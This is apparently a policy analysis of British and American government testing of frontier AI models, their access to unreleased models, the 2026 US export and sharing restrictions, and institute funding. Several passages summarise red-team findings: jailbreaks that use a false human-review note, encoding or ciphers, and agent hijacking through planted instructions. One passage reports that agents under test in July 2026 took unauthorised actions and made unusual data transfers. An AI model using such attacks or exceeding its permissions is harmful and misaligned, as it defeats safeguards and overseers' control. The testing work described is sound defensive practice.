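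The first evaluation was of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released on 22 October 2024. The US and UK institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* says that they had the model for "a limited period" but doesn't give the number of days. If the US institute got access only after signing its agreement, it had less than eight weeks. Each institute ran its own tests, and both sent their first findings to Anthropic before the release.

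The model's abilities were mostly unremarkable. It solved 13 of the US centre's 40 hacking challenges, one fewer than the best older model. On the UK institute's apprentice-level cybersecurity tests, it solved 36 per cent, against 29 per cent for its rivals. When the US centre used it as an agent to improve other AI models, it achieved on average 57 per cent of the best human improvement, against 48 per cent for the next-best model.

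US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that the model did worse than human experts in every category except reading tables on a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical biology laboratory work. But it beat the experts on questions about DNA and protein sequences when the US centre gave it software for handling them. The UK institute kept its own biology findings private.

The testers also tried jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's refusals. The US centre used only published jailbreaks and got past the safeguards in most cases. The UK institute also used private ones and got past the safeguards "routinely". Anthropic therefore had evidence before the launch that its safeguards were weak, and launched the model on schedule. The institutes' overview mentions no change made in response. Other models at the time had the same weakness, and the institutes stressed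 that their results were not a verdict on whether to release the model, so the launch doesn't show that Anthropic was reckless. The institutes had real access in this first case, but it is hard to see any influence.

The second joint test covered OpenAI's o1, released on 5 December 2024. According to the report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), OpenAI supplied an early version that did not have all the protections planned for the public one. This version also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. Staff adjusted their agents to work around these problems, ran all the tests, fixed more of the remaining faults and ran all the tests again. They therefore spent much of their limited time getting the model to work properly.

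On the US centre's 40 hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 per cent at least once in ten attempts and the best older model solved 35 per cent, a difference of four challenges. By the report's method, the standard error of the higher figure is about eight percentage points, so the gap could easily reflect which challenges were in the set. On the UK institute's 47 challenges, o1 did no better than the best older model at apprentice level and worse on easier tasks.

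The Ada Lovelace Institute had warned in May of a "bait-and-switch", in which a developer gives testers one version of a model and releases another in its products. The o1 test is a mild example. The missing protections probably made it easier to measure what the model could do, but the institutes made no claims about other versions, and safeguards were not among the three areas they reported on. Their caution was sensible, but it limited what the public could learn about the model OpenAI sold.

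Specialists from the National Security Agency and the American cybersecurity agency read the records of o1's hacking attempts and judged how realistic the tasks were. Their review improved the test, and a government tester can arrange such help far more easily than a nonprofit can. But this advantage does not explain why OpenAI supplied the model.

The timing suggests that American involvement did more than the prime minister's support to secure access. OpenAI and Anthropic had not shared unreleased models with Britain by April 2024. Both signed agreements with the US centre in August, and both had been through a joint test by December. Labour had also come to power in the meantime, promising binding rules for the largest developers. Either change would count as government pressure, but neither depended on a prime minister's personal interest in the institute.

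### Faults that developers fixed in 2025

The published accounts of tests in 2025 give much more detail about what developers changed. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a year of work with both institutes, much of it on filters that detect and block jailbreaks. The testers examined several versions of these filters on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 before release, and continued this work afterwards.

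Anthropic gave the testers models with every level of protection, from none to full. They could develop an attack on an unprotected model and then refine it against progressively stronger safeguards. Anthropic also gave them the design of the safeguards, a list of known weaknesses and the scores that the filters assigned to each message, so they could see at once how close an attack had come to succeeding. At critical stages the two sides were in touch daily. This was most of what the UK institute had asked for in its first year, except that it could not train the models further itself.

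Anthropic lists several faults that the government testers found:

- The filters let harmful requests through if the text falsely claimed that a human had already reviewed it. Anthropic patched this.
- A universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many different harmful requests, encoded the conversation so that the filters missed it. Anthropic redesigned the structure of its safeguards to deal with the whole class of attack.
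- Requests written in cipher, or with some characters replaced, also got through, and Anthropic improved its detection of them.
- An automated system built by the testers turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one. Anthropic was still using that result to improve its safeguards in September 2025.

OpenAI reported a similar experience with ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a computer for its user. The US centre found two new security flaws in it. OpenAI says the centre combined ordinary software weaknesses with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. The combined attack worked about half the time. The centre used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

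The UK institute worked on a different risk. According to a summary in BrainAI Pro's *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), it had been attacking ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5's safeguards against biological misuse since May, in weekly rounds, using tools unavailable to the public.

Both companies had an interest in describing the work favourably, and they published their accounts on the same day, 12 September. Two weeks later, *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing* (Hersey, 2025) linked the companies' closer relationships with testers to efforts to avoid strict British and American rules. The accounts are still specific enough to be convincing. A company that only wanted good publicity would probably not have admitted that outsiders broke its defences with a false note about human review.

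These are the clearest cases of influence over developers, and they fit two of the competing explanations. Anthropic says that governments bring deep expertise in cybersecurity, intelligence analysis and threat modelling, which supports the argument that companies wanted something the state could offer. But the company also got free and very skilled testing, which the third view says it wanted. Anthropic describes the relationship as growing from "initial consultations" to continuous testing, which suggests that successful work by technical staff did more to deepen access than ministers did. By this time, the names of both institutes no longer included the word "safety".

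At least some safeguards got stronger. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds that experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak the later one for certain kinds of request. It also says the institute found weaknesses in every system it tested. These findings don't show how much of the improvement came from the institute's tests, because developers were also paying private testers and doing their own research.

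### Google DeepMind's missed test

Access did not improve everywhere. Google DeepMind had been the only company to cooperate in early 2024, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without first giving it to the UK institute. TIME confirmed this in August, when the campaign group PauseAI UK published a letter of complaint whose signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne. The company said it had shared the model with the institute, so the institute must have received it after the release.

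The missed test also weakens the excuse that practical difficulties caused the 2024 shortfall. Google DeepMind had already arranged an early test, so by 2025 it had presumably solved the contract and security problems. A rushed launch is a more likely reason for the missed test. Although the company is based in the same city as the ministers, they apparently did not or could not make it delay the launch.

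Google DeepMind later resumed early access. In a question of January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a parliamentarian assumed that the company had given the UK institute Gemini 3 before release, and asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had done the same with their latest models. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that, for commercial and security reasons, the government does not give "a running commentary" on which models it has received. Donelan had given much the same answer 21 months earlier under a different government.

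Because of this secrecy, outsiders mostly learn about access when a developer or the institute chooses to announce it. They are therefore more likely to hear about successful tests than refusals, and access was probably less consistent than the published record shows. Raconteur noted that the institute had published only two detailed evaluations, although it had also reported on attacks against 22 unnamed models.

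Official totals of models tested do not help much in showing whether the institute got the access it was promised. In October 2025, Narayan said that the institute had tested more than 30 models since its founding (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). On 28 April 2026, a minister gave the same figure (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*). The institute had certainly tested new models in those six months, so officials had probably reused the earlier number. The minister also said that the institute's findings lead to "tangible changes" before deployment, but gave no example.

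### Mythos Preview and the tests of July 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in networks around the world. The Star reported that the UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely.

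The main result came that spring, when the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete a simulated attack on a company's network much faster than a skilled human hacker. The attack has 32 steps and would usually take such a hacker about 20 hours. In late 2024, the best models had failed more than half of the institute's apprentice-level challenges, though the two exercises are too different for a precise comparison.

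Anthropic had probably supplied the model before announcing it, because six days is less time than the institute once allowed for even its lightest round of testing and reporting. The Star does not mention whether the company removed any safeguards. It says the institute's researchers get no information about how leading models are trained.

Britain's special treatment is good evidence that its institute had an advantage over other governments' testers, but it is less clear that the advantage was closeness to ministers. France's institute also answers partly to its prime minister's office, and it did not receive Mythos Preview. Neither did the institutes of Australia and Japan, which had agreements with Anthropic. The UK institute had about 100 staff and had spent more than a year finding weaknesses in Anthropic's safeguards. A company that needed a quick and credible opinion on a dangerous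 hacking tool had an obvious reason to choose it, regardless of the prime minister's views. Ministers had helped indirectly by funding that expertise.

The institute had equally deep access in the July tests that ended in unauthorised actions. eWeek names the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and lists reduced safeguards and internet connections among the sources of risk. The runs took place from 25 to 28 July. OpenAI says that the institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers on the last day, and that staff stopped the tests and contained the activity within about an hour. The runs had been going for up to three days by then.

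After a test went wrong on the internet, OpenAI thanked the institute and said it looked forward to working with it again. In 2024 companies had given fear of leaks as a reason not to share models, but OpenAI kept cooperating and evidently thought the tests were worth the risk.

### Washington's agreements of May 2026

On 5 May 2026 the US centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic already had them, which brought the number of leading developers with public agreements to five. NIST says the agreements cover testing before and after release as well as joint research. They allow tests in classified environments, and specialists from across the government can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

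The centre's count of more than 40 evaluations cannot be compared directly with the British figure of more than 30 models, because a tester may evaluate one model several times.

The centre renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the commerce secretary's directives. NIST does not say which clauses changed, but its public description in 2024 stressed safety risks and cooperation with the UK institute, while its announcement of May 2026 covers national security, voluntary improvements to products and "the state of international AI competition". The 2026 announcement does not mention Britain or use the word "safety".

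Here the executive's control over the testers visibly affected the terms of access. An appointed official changed what the centre wanted, and two developers that had signed under the previous president accepted new terms. This supports the second view on the risk of redirection. But the programme also grew from two announced partners to five, so the centre kept its access despite the redirection.

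Closeness to ministers may even have helped access to grow. Secretary Lutnick had made the centre the industry's main point of contact in the federal government for testing commercial AI. Companies could deal with one office, which could also bring in the intelligence agencies, instead of talking to many offices separately. Only the executive could offer that convenience. It is unclear from the record whether it persuaded Google DeepMind, Microsoft or xAI, all of which also had federal business to protect.

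| Model and date | Tester | Time before release | Safeguards | Main finding | Change by the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unnamed model, by May 2024 | UK institute | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | Both | "Limited period" | Built-in safeguards tested | Jailbreaks usually worked | None reported |
| o1, December 2024 | Both | "Limited period" | Not yet complete | Little clear advance in hacking | None reported |
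| Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, 2025 | Both | Not published; tests continued after release | From none to full | Several universal jailbreaks | Patches and a redesign of the safeguards |
| ChatGPT Agent, 2025 | US centre | Not published | In place | Two flaws; attack worked about half the time | Fixed within one business day |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | UK institute | None | Not published | Not published | Not published |
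| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | UK institute | No public release; findings six days after the announcement | Not published | Fast progress on a 32-step network attack | Not published |
| Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | UK institute | Not published | Reduced | Agents took unauthorised actions | Not published |

### Whether access followed political attention

The timing of Britain's access suggests that a leader's attention did not produce it. In the year after Sunak met the three chief executives, Britain had one known early test. It gained deeper access in 2025 under Starmer, who had made no comparable personal request to the companies in public. The institute lost access for 17 days in autumn 2026, when it belonged to the prime minister's own department.

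The American record initially suggests the same conclusion. Testing continued after Trump replaced Biden, and the announced programme then more than doubled, even though the new administration had removed "safety" from the centre's name.

Although the Trump administration had dropped the word "safety", by May 2026 its officials were considering rules for vetting AI models that had some similarities to the British approach, The Star reported. The new agreements therefore came at a time of growing political interest, though that interest was more in national security and competition with China than in safety as Biden's officials had meant it. This is compatible with the idea that political attention brings access, but it rules out the narrower idea that companies cooperate only with governments that share their stated worries about AI. A centre with orders to protect American companies from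 foreign regulation may well have been an easier partner for them.

Mythos Preview could also explain both developments. A model that its developer thought too dangerous to release would have alarmed the White House and given other companies a reason to want expert testing and the government's goodwill. If so, attention and access rose together because models had become better at hacking, and neither caused the other. The agreements may also have been under negotiation before April, in which case Mythos Preview had little to do with them.

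Defenders of the first view can also reply that political backing works slowly. They can argue that Sunak's promises and money in 2023 produced a capable institute by 2025, and that the companies then gave it access because its tests were good. This is plausible, and it fits the institute's growth from about 30 technical researchers in May 2024 to roughly 100 employees two years later. But it also brings the first view much closer to the third, because the companies would be giving access out of their own interest in the tests, and a minister would be needed mainly to fund the testing.

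On the public record, the nonprofit METR got more access from Meta than the British or American government did. Meta refused Britain access in 2024, saying it answered to American rules, yet the US centre did not name it as a partner in May 2026 either. Earlier in 2026, Meta had shared its best internal models with METR. It may have had a private arrangement with one of the institutes, and for years it published the weights of its main models, so testers could examine those without its help.

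## What happened when Washington asked developers to hold models back from Britain

Until the summer of 2026, each developer decided with the UK institute whether British testers saw a model before its release. Then, between June and September, the American government used an export order and later a series of requests to control who could see the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both are American companies, so Washington has legal powers over them that London lacks.

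### An export order takes two models offline

In early June President Trump signed an executive order inviting developers to show their most capable models to the US government before anyone else. The preview was voluntary and could last up to 30 days before a developer's trusted partners received the model, according to the German broadcaster DW. A classified threshold determines which models the order covers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence think tank RUSI. Foreign governments therefore cannot tell in advance which models Washington will expect to see first.

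On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of Mythos 5 with safeguards that limit its help with hacking and other dangerous work. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company an export control directive that barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, from both models. Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers to be sure of complying.

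In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepted the order but objected to it. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, which involved asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix its flaws, and replied that other public models could do the same. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a clear process set out in law. The statement also mentions that the UK institute had helped to attack Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch. As worded, the directive would have shut out those British testers too.

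Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) gives the fullest account of the dispute, though much of it comes from one unnamed US official. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had warned the administration about the jailbreak. Lutnick telephoned Dario Amodei on Trump's instructions. Amodei called back to say the order would force the models offline, and Lutnick told him that was the goal. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington with proposed fixes. The US centre and the National Security Agency judged them inadequate, and Anthropic made further fixes.

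If the official's account is right, this is the clearest known case of government testers delaying a model's return to the market. But the centre's voluntary agreement with Anthropic gave it no power to cause such a delay. Its verdict mattered because the Commerce Department had already taken the models offline under export law.

Britain asked for an exemption and apparently did not get one. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* described days of lobbying by Downing Street and cited a source who had told the *Telegraph* there was "zero chance" of an exemption. American officials indicated that any relief would probably apply to every country at once. Keir Starmer was expected to raise the matter with Trump at the G7 summit in France, but according to RUSI, the directive was not discussed when leaders met there with Trump and the AI companies.

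On 26 June the administration let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a group of American organisations. GigaLaw's *Trump Administration Lifts Some Limits on Anthropic's AI Models* cites a letter from Lutnick that *The Wall Street Journal* had seen. On 30 June the administration lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. As the American officials had predicted, British customers got it back at the same time as everyone else.

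Foreign members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for sharing its Mythos models with approved organisations, still had to wait for Mythos 5. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it was coordinating with the government about them. No export control now blocked their access, so Anthropic was deferring to Washington without a legal order to do so.

### Requests in place of orders

By then the White House had tried a softer method on OpenAI. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House science office had asked the company to restrict GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. The government had never before asked an American AI company to limit a launch in advance. The report relied on a single unnamed source.

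Three weeks later, CNBC cited two unnamed people who said that the administration was now dictating which organisations could use the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The companies had previously chosen those partners themselves, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. An official denied the story, and Benzinga's *Trump Administration Seeks Control* quotes the official as saying that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies".

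Both accounts could be accurate. A company can formally make the decision itself and still feel unable to refuse a request from a government that took a competitor's products offline five weeks earlier.

The UK institute still had access in late July, when it tested Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The White House had therefore either exempted British testers from whatever control it had acquired over the distribution of models or approved their access, but outsiders could not tell which. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, wrote that month that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms.

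### Mythos 5.1 and the request about British testers

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to the UK institute. The *Financial Times* revealed this about a week later, and reported that comparable American organisations had received the model. This was the first known exclusion since Anthropic's testing with the institute had become routine. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the newspaper's claim that no developer had previously kept a major model from the institute before launch, which is too strong because the institute had also missed Claude 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

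Anthropic did not explain the decision to the press. Its launch announcement described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and said the company was working with the US government to widen access, at home and abroad, as quickly as possible. British officials thought Anthropic was going along with the Trump administration, according to the *Financial Times*. They had some reason to think so, because Anthropic had offered the US government more early access during the June dispute to help end the export controls, according to earlier IT Pro coverage linked in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

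In public the British government avoided criticising Anthropic. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told IT Pro that the institute was still working closely with the company, and that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release only a week earlier. But Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described private fears in Britain that only Washington would end up reviewing frontier models.

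On 24 September Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) attributes the story to a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The official said that the White House wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, and that it felt entitled to go first because the companies were American.

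The same official called this "our policy with every new frontier model" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). If so, the policy did not always prevent British testing before release, because the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release earlier that month. American testers may have finished with that model in time. Putting the American review first does little harm to British testing when the review is quick and the launch is weeks away, but it rules out British testing before release when the review lasts until the launch.

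It is also unclear which models the request covered. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connects it to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The companies had released all three on 22 September, two days before Politico's story, so anyone in Britain could already use them. If the request covered these models, British testers had already missed the chance to find faults before launch, and continuing to withhold access from them would have mattered mainly for versions with fewer safeguards.

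A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day, and de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment. The evidence for each step varies a good deal:

| Date in 2026 | Event | On the record | Known only from unnamed people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Export directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic's statement | Lutnick's calls to Amodei; American testers' rejection of the first fixes |
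| 26 to 30 June | Partial, then full, lifting of the controls | Anthropic's statement | The agencies' reasons for approving |
| 17 July | Reports that the White House was choosing who received new models | Nothing | The claim itself, and an official's denial |
| 1 September | Release of Mythos 5.1 without British testing | Anthropic's announcement; de Zoete's acknowledgement | Comparable American organisations' access to the model |
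| 24 September | Report of ONCD's request | Nothing at the time | The request, from American sources and a British official |
| 11 October | Report of the reversal | The AI minister's confirmation the next day | The minister's private lobbying |

### How the request ended

The *Telegraph* reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed its position. Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed the next day that the UK institute would keep testing the most powerful models before release, and said Britain had worked closely with the United States to secure this. *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters story in the *Straits Times*, says developers could now share models with Britain "without running afoul" of the administration.

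Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access runs from Politico's story to the *Telegraph*'s, so it measures how long the public knew about the request. The interruption did not match those dates exactly. Mythos 5.1 had been on the market for 40 days when the *Telegraph* reported the reversal, but British testers had worked on GPT-6 Astra shortly before or after its launch. ONCD may also have made its request well before anyone reported it.

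The published explanations mostly credit Narayan. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises the *Telegraph*'s account of his behind-the-scenes lobbying. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Narayan himself mentioned a recent AI summit with King Charles, which had brought ministers and technology executives together. A minister who wins back access benefits if people believe that lobbying worked, and no named American official has supported that explanation in the published reports.

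Andy Burnham met Trump at the United Nations on 22 September, two days before the request became public. No published account reports that they discussed the institute or that Burnham intervened later, though he may have done so privately. The only reported intervention by a prime minister in this episode was Starmer's in June, which failed to win an exemption.

Washington may also have had its own reasons to give way. It had asked the companies to wait only until American officials had tested the models, so the hold could have lapsed when testing finished. Reuters saw the reversal as part of a softer line on AI safety, noting that Trump's AI task force had announced two days earlier that developers must report security incidents. Brookings' *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* had given a commercial reason after the June order, arguing that the administration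 could hardly sell American AI abroad while refusing allies the best models. Narayan's lobbying could also have contributed, and it would have had a better chance if American officials already wanted to end the dispute.

Little public evidence shows how the restored access has worked since. Anthropic later released a successor to the withheld model. Its product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes access for vetted organisations but does not mention the UK institute. Narayan said he was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models, but added that a country relying on another's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

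### Whether a British law would have helped

On one reading, the episode shows the limits of British ministers' support. The institute had just moved into the prime minister's department, and the minister responsible for AI now sat in the cabinet, but an office in the White House still interrupted the tests. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

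But a British law might not have secured access to the models either. Its effect would depend on whether Washington orders developers to withhold them or asks them to.

An order like the June directive would put a developer under conflicting legal duties to share a model with British testers and to keep it from foreigners. An American company would almost certainly obey the American order. Its headquarters, most of its staff and much of its computing power are within reach of American courts, while Britain could threaten only its British business.

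A company has more freedom to refuse a request than an order. In September, Anthropic could refuse Britain without breaking any law, while refusing the White House risked another dispute like the one in June. If British law had required Anthropic to share the model, holding it back would have been illegal, while ignoring the White House would only have been unwise. Anthropic could also have told American officials that the law required it to share, which is easier than telling them that it preferred to. The White House could still have turned its request into an order. RUSI makes the general point that after the directive, companies know that what they offer voluntarily "can also be commanded".

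The wording of the law would also matter. A duty to allow testing before a model goes on sale in Britain would not have covered Mythos 5.1 at launch, because Anthropic was supplying it only to American organisations. To cover it, Parliament would have had to base the duty on Anthropic's other business in Britain. That would be a much more aggressive claim over a foreign product, and Washington would probably resist it.

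The European Union is a partial test of whether strong legislation secures access to new models, because its powers over developers became enforceable a month before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks, but did not have Mythos 5.1, according to The Next Web. This is only weak evidence against legislation, because ENISA does not enforce the AI Act and there is no sign that the Commission tried to use its powers in this case.

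Narayan told Reuters' Paul Sandle that summer that the government would consider regulation if it came to seem useful. The episode gives him a reason to want a law against requests like those made in September, but much less reason to expect that the law would still work if Washington issued an export order.

### Whether only a government could have restored the access

The outcome can also be read as evidence that closeness to ministers helped. The disagreement was between two governments, and a minister could raise it with American counterparts in a way that a private laboratory or a university could not. If the *Telegraph*'s account is right, Narayan's lobbying is one of the best examples of a minister's support producing access, since he obtained something specific from the people who were blocking it.

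This supports giving an institute ties to government more than it supports placing one inside a ministry. Ministers can lobby for organisations they do not run. In June, Downing Street lobbied for every British user of Anthropic's models, most of whom were private customers. Narayan could have made the same case for an arm's-length institute, although he might have tried less hard if it had embarrassed him or if he could not claim it as an achievement.

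An organisation's nationality also seems to have mattered more than whether it was part of a government. The American nonprofit METR still had its team inside Anthropic while the White House was asking the company to hold models back from Britain. METR needed no minister to defend its access because no government was trying to remove it. A British nonprofit would have been exposed to the American request and would have had a weaker claim to help from British diplomats than a government institute had.

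Diplomacy may also have a drawback, because once two governments negotiate over access, either can link it to trade, defence or any other dispute, and the institute's testers have no control over what their ministers are prepared to give up. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, suggested that Britain might see American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", a reference to its regulation of online speech. There is no evidence that the administration asked for anything of this kind in October.

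### McBride's two-year limit

Keegan McBride, who directs science, technology and AI policy at the Tony Blair Institute, called the Mythos 5.1 exclusion "just the start of what is to come". He argued that any British AI strategy relying on the UK institute beyond the next two years "is unserious". He reasoned that Washington increasingly treats America's lead in AI as a security asset, so it can see a British-led network of institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

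About two weeks after McBride's post, a Politico story supported part of his argument by showing that the exclusion was more than one company's choice. The later reversal was evidence against him, because an administration that wanted to keep foreign governments away from its companies' models permanently would have had no reason to relent. His figure of two years seems to be a judgement about the direction of American policy rather than a conclusion from his argument.

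American companies and officials also benefit from British testing. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, called the exclusion a "worrying precedent" and noted that the UK institute has more overall capacity than the US centre. Anthropic had spent more than a year repairing faults that the institute helped to find. If the White House wants secure American systems, it loses useful help by excluding the British testers, at least until the US centre grows. McBride could reply that this loss gives Washington a reason to expand its own centre, after which it would need Britain less.

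Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead accept that Britain can no longer take early access for granted, and argue that the institute has valuable work to do without it. They suggest research on how to verify claims about AI systems and how to identify and trace AI agents. Because the institute belongs to neither of the two AI superpowers, they think it could act as an honest broker between them on technical questions. It can also test open-weight models, and closed ones after their release, without asking Washington.

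That work would keep the institute useful, but it would not get faults fixed before a launch. Some of the institute's specialists probably accept lower pay because they can work on models that few others have seen, and they might leave if that stopped. McBride therefore makes a persuasive case against building a national strategy on models that another government can withhold, but a much weaker case that the institute will have little value in 2028.

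## What closeness brought in money and in influence on policy

The US government could interrupt the UK institute's access to models, but it did not control the institute's budget or decide whether British ministers acted on its findings. The two institutes differ more in their budgets than in almost anything else. Both belong to government departments, but the British one has nearly nine times as much to spend each year.

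### British money since 2023

Sunak's government announced £100 million for the Foundation Model Taskforce on 24 April 2023, eight weeks before it named a chair. The government at first wanted the Taskforce to help Britain build and adopt large AI models as well as to make them safe. A month after the announcement, Sunak met the three chief executives at 10 Downing Street, and The Star traces the institute to that meeting. Sunak recalled the executives telling him that AI's abilities were accelerating and that the pace was "surprising even to them". By November he had turned the Taskforce into a testing institute.

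The meeting therefore probably changed the purpose of the money more than the amount. Ministers could not have so quickly redirected a body with its own statute and board. The testers benefited here from the ministerial control that critics of embedding worry about.

In the institute's founding paper of November 2023, the government promised to continue the Taskforce's 2024–25 budget every year until the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed the money. Labour took office eight months later and kept funding the institute, which now reports funding of £66 million a financial year.

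The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) also mentions £200 million from the last Spending Review, in which the Treasury sets departments' budgets for several years. The 2025 review covered three years of day-to-day spending, and three years at £66 million come to £198 million. Much of the £200 million may therefore be the institute's existing budget described differently, though some may have gone to cyber defence.

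The autumn 2026 Budget brought a clearer increase. The Prime Minister's Office gives the total as £500 million, for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences that use AI, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The institute's own share is £120 million, or about a quarter. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists it with three other sums for AI security:

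- £165 million for biosecurity, including £100 million for a new AI Biosecurity Lab
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in critical infrastructure
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield" of AI-assisted defences

With the institute's share, these come to £415 million. The two offices may be counting different things, since the Prime Minister's Office does not mention biosecurity when it describes the £500 million. How much the institute's yearly budget will grow depends on how long the £120 million has to last. Over three years it would add £40 million a year, bringing the yearly budget to £106 million.

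OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The laboratory is separate from the institute, but a government that accepts this much help from two companies may find it harder to confront them over a bad test result.

The AI Security Institute also has priority use of public computers, which it values at more than £1.5 billion. That figure covers the AI Research Resource, which is a group of machines for researchers, and a programme to build a much faster "exascale" supercomputer. Priority moves the institute up the queue but does not give it £1.5 billion to spend. Priority use is most useful for the institute's own experiments and for testing open-weight models, because developers can run closed models on their own machines.

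This benefit has been less secure than the budget. In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including the exascale machine planned for Edinburgh, saying the Conservatives had never set aside the money. It revived the Edinburgh project ten months later.

### Ten million dollars in Washington

The US institute started in November 2023 with no money of its own. Congress approved up to $10 million for it the following March, and ABC News gives the same annual figure for November 2026.

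The UK institute's £66 million is worth about $89 million at the exchange rate in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the new British money covers three years, the British budget will be about 14 times the American one. The Chancellor also plans to spend £10 million a year on studying how AI will change jobs, which is more than the US centre receives for all its work.

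| Year | UK institute and its predecessor | US centre |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £100 million for the Taskforce | No separate budget |
| 2024 | Promise to continue the 2024–25 budget each year to the end of the decade | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | £66 million a year; £200 million at the Spending Review, perhaps partly for other bodies | $10 million |
| 2026 | £66 million a year; another £120 million announced in October | $10 million |

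These figures probably overstate the difference in testing capacity. Specialists from other American agencies join the centre's tests, presumably on their own agencies' payrolls, and the UK institute is arranging more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. The American sum is still small. If each employee cost $250,000 a year in salary, pension and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing.

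The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff, in addition to its policy and operations staff. It calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research.

### Paying researchers more than other civil servants

Civil service pay scales can make it hard for a department to recruit AI researchers, even if it has a large budget. In 2025 the institute advertised its most senior research jobs at £145,000, made up of a normal civil service base salary of about £69,000 and a "technical talent allowance" of about £76,000. The institute placed these jobs outside the pay framework for the government's other digital specialists.

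A directorate cannot grant itself an exemption like this, so it needed support from its department and the Treasury. With the exemption, the team grew from one AI researcher in mid-2023 to about 30 by May 2024.

MPs recognised the achievement and saw how easily a government could undo it. Research Professional News reported that the Commons science committee praised an "impressive and growing" team that month and urged the next government to keep giving the institute the power to recruit. In November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee was still asking ministers to protect the institute's access to talent. It described that access and developers' voluntary cooperation as foundations of the institute's work.

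Being embedded in government probably made the exemptions faster to arrange, but a body can have them without being embedded. ARIA, the arm's-length science funder, also has considerable freedom over pay. The US centre is just as embedded as the UK institute but has recruited far fewer people.

### Whether a leader's interest explains the difference

Two bodies embedded in departments had very different budgets, so placing testers inside a department does not by itself bring much money. A common explanation is that funding depends on a leader's interest, whatever the body's legal form.

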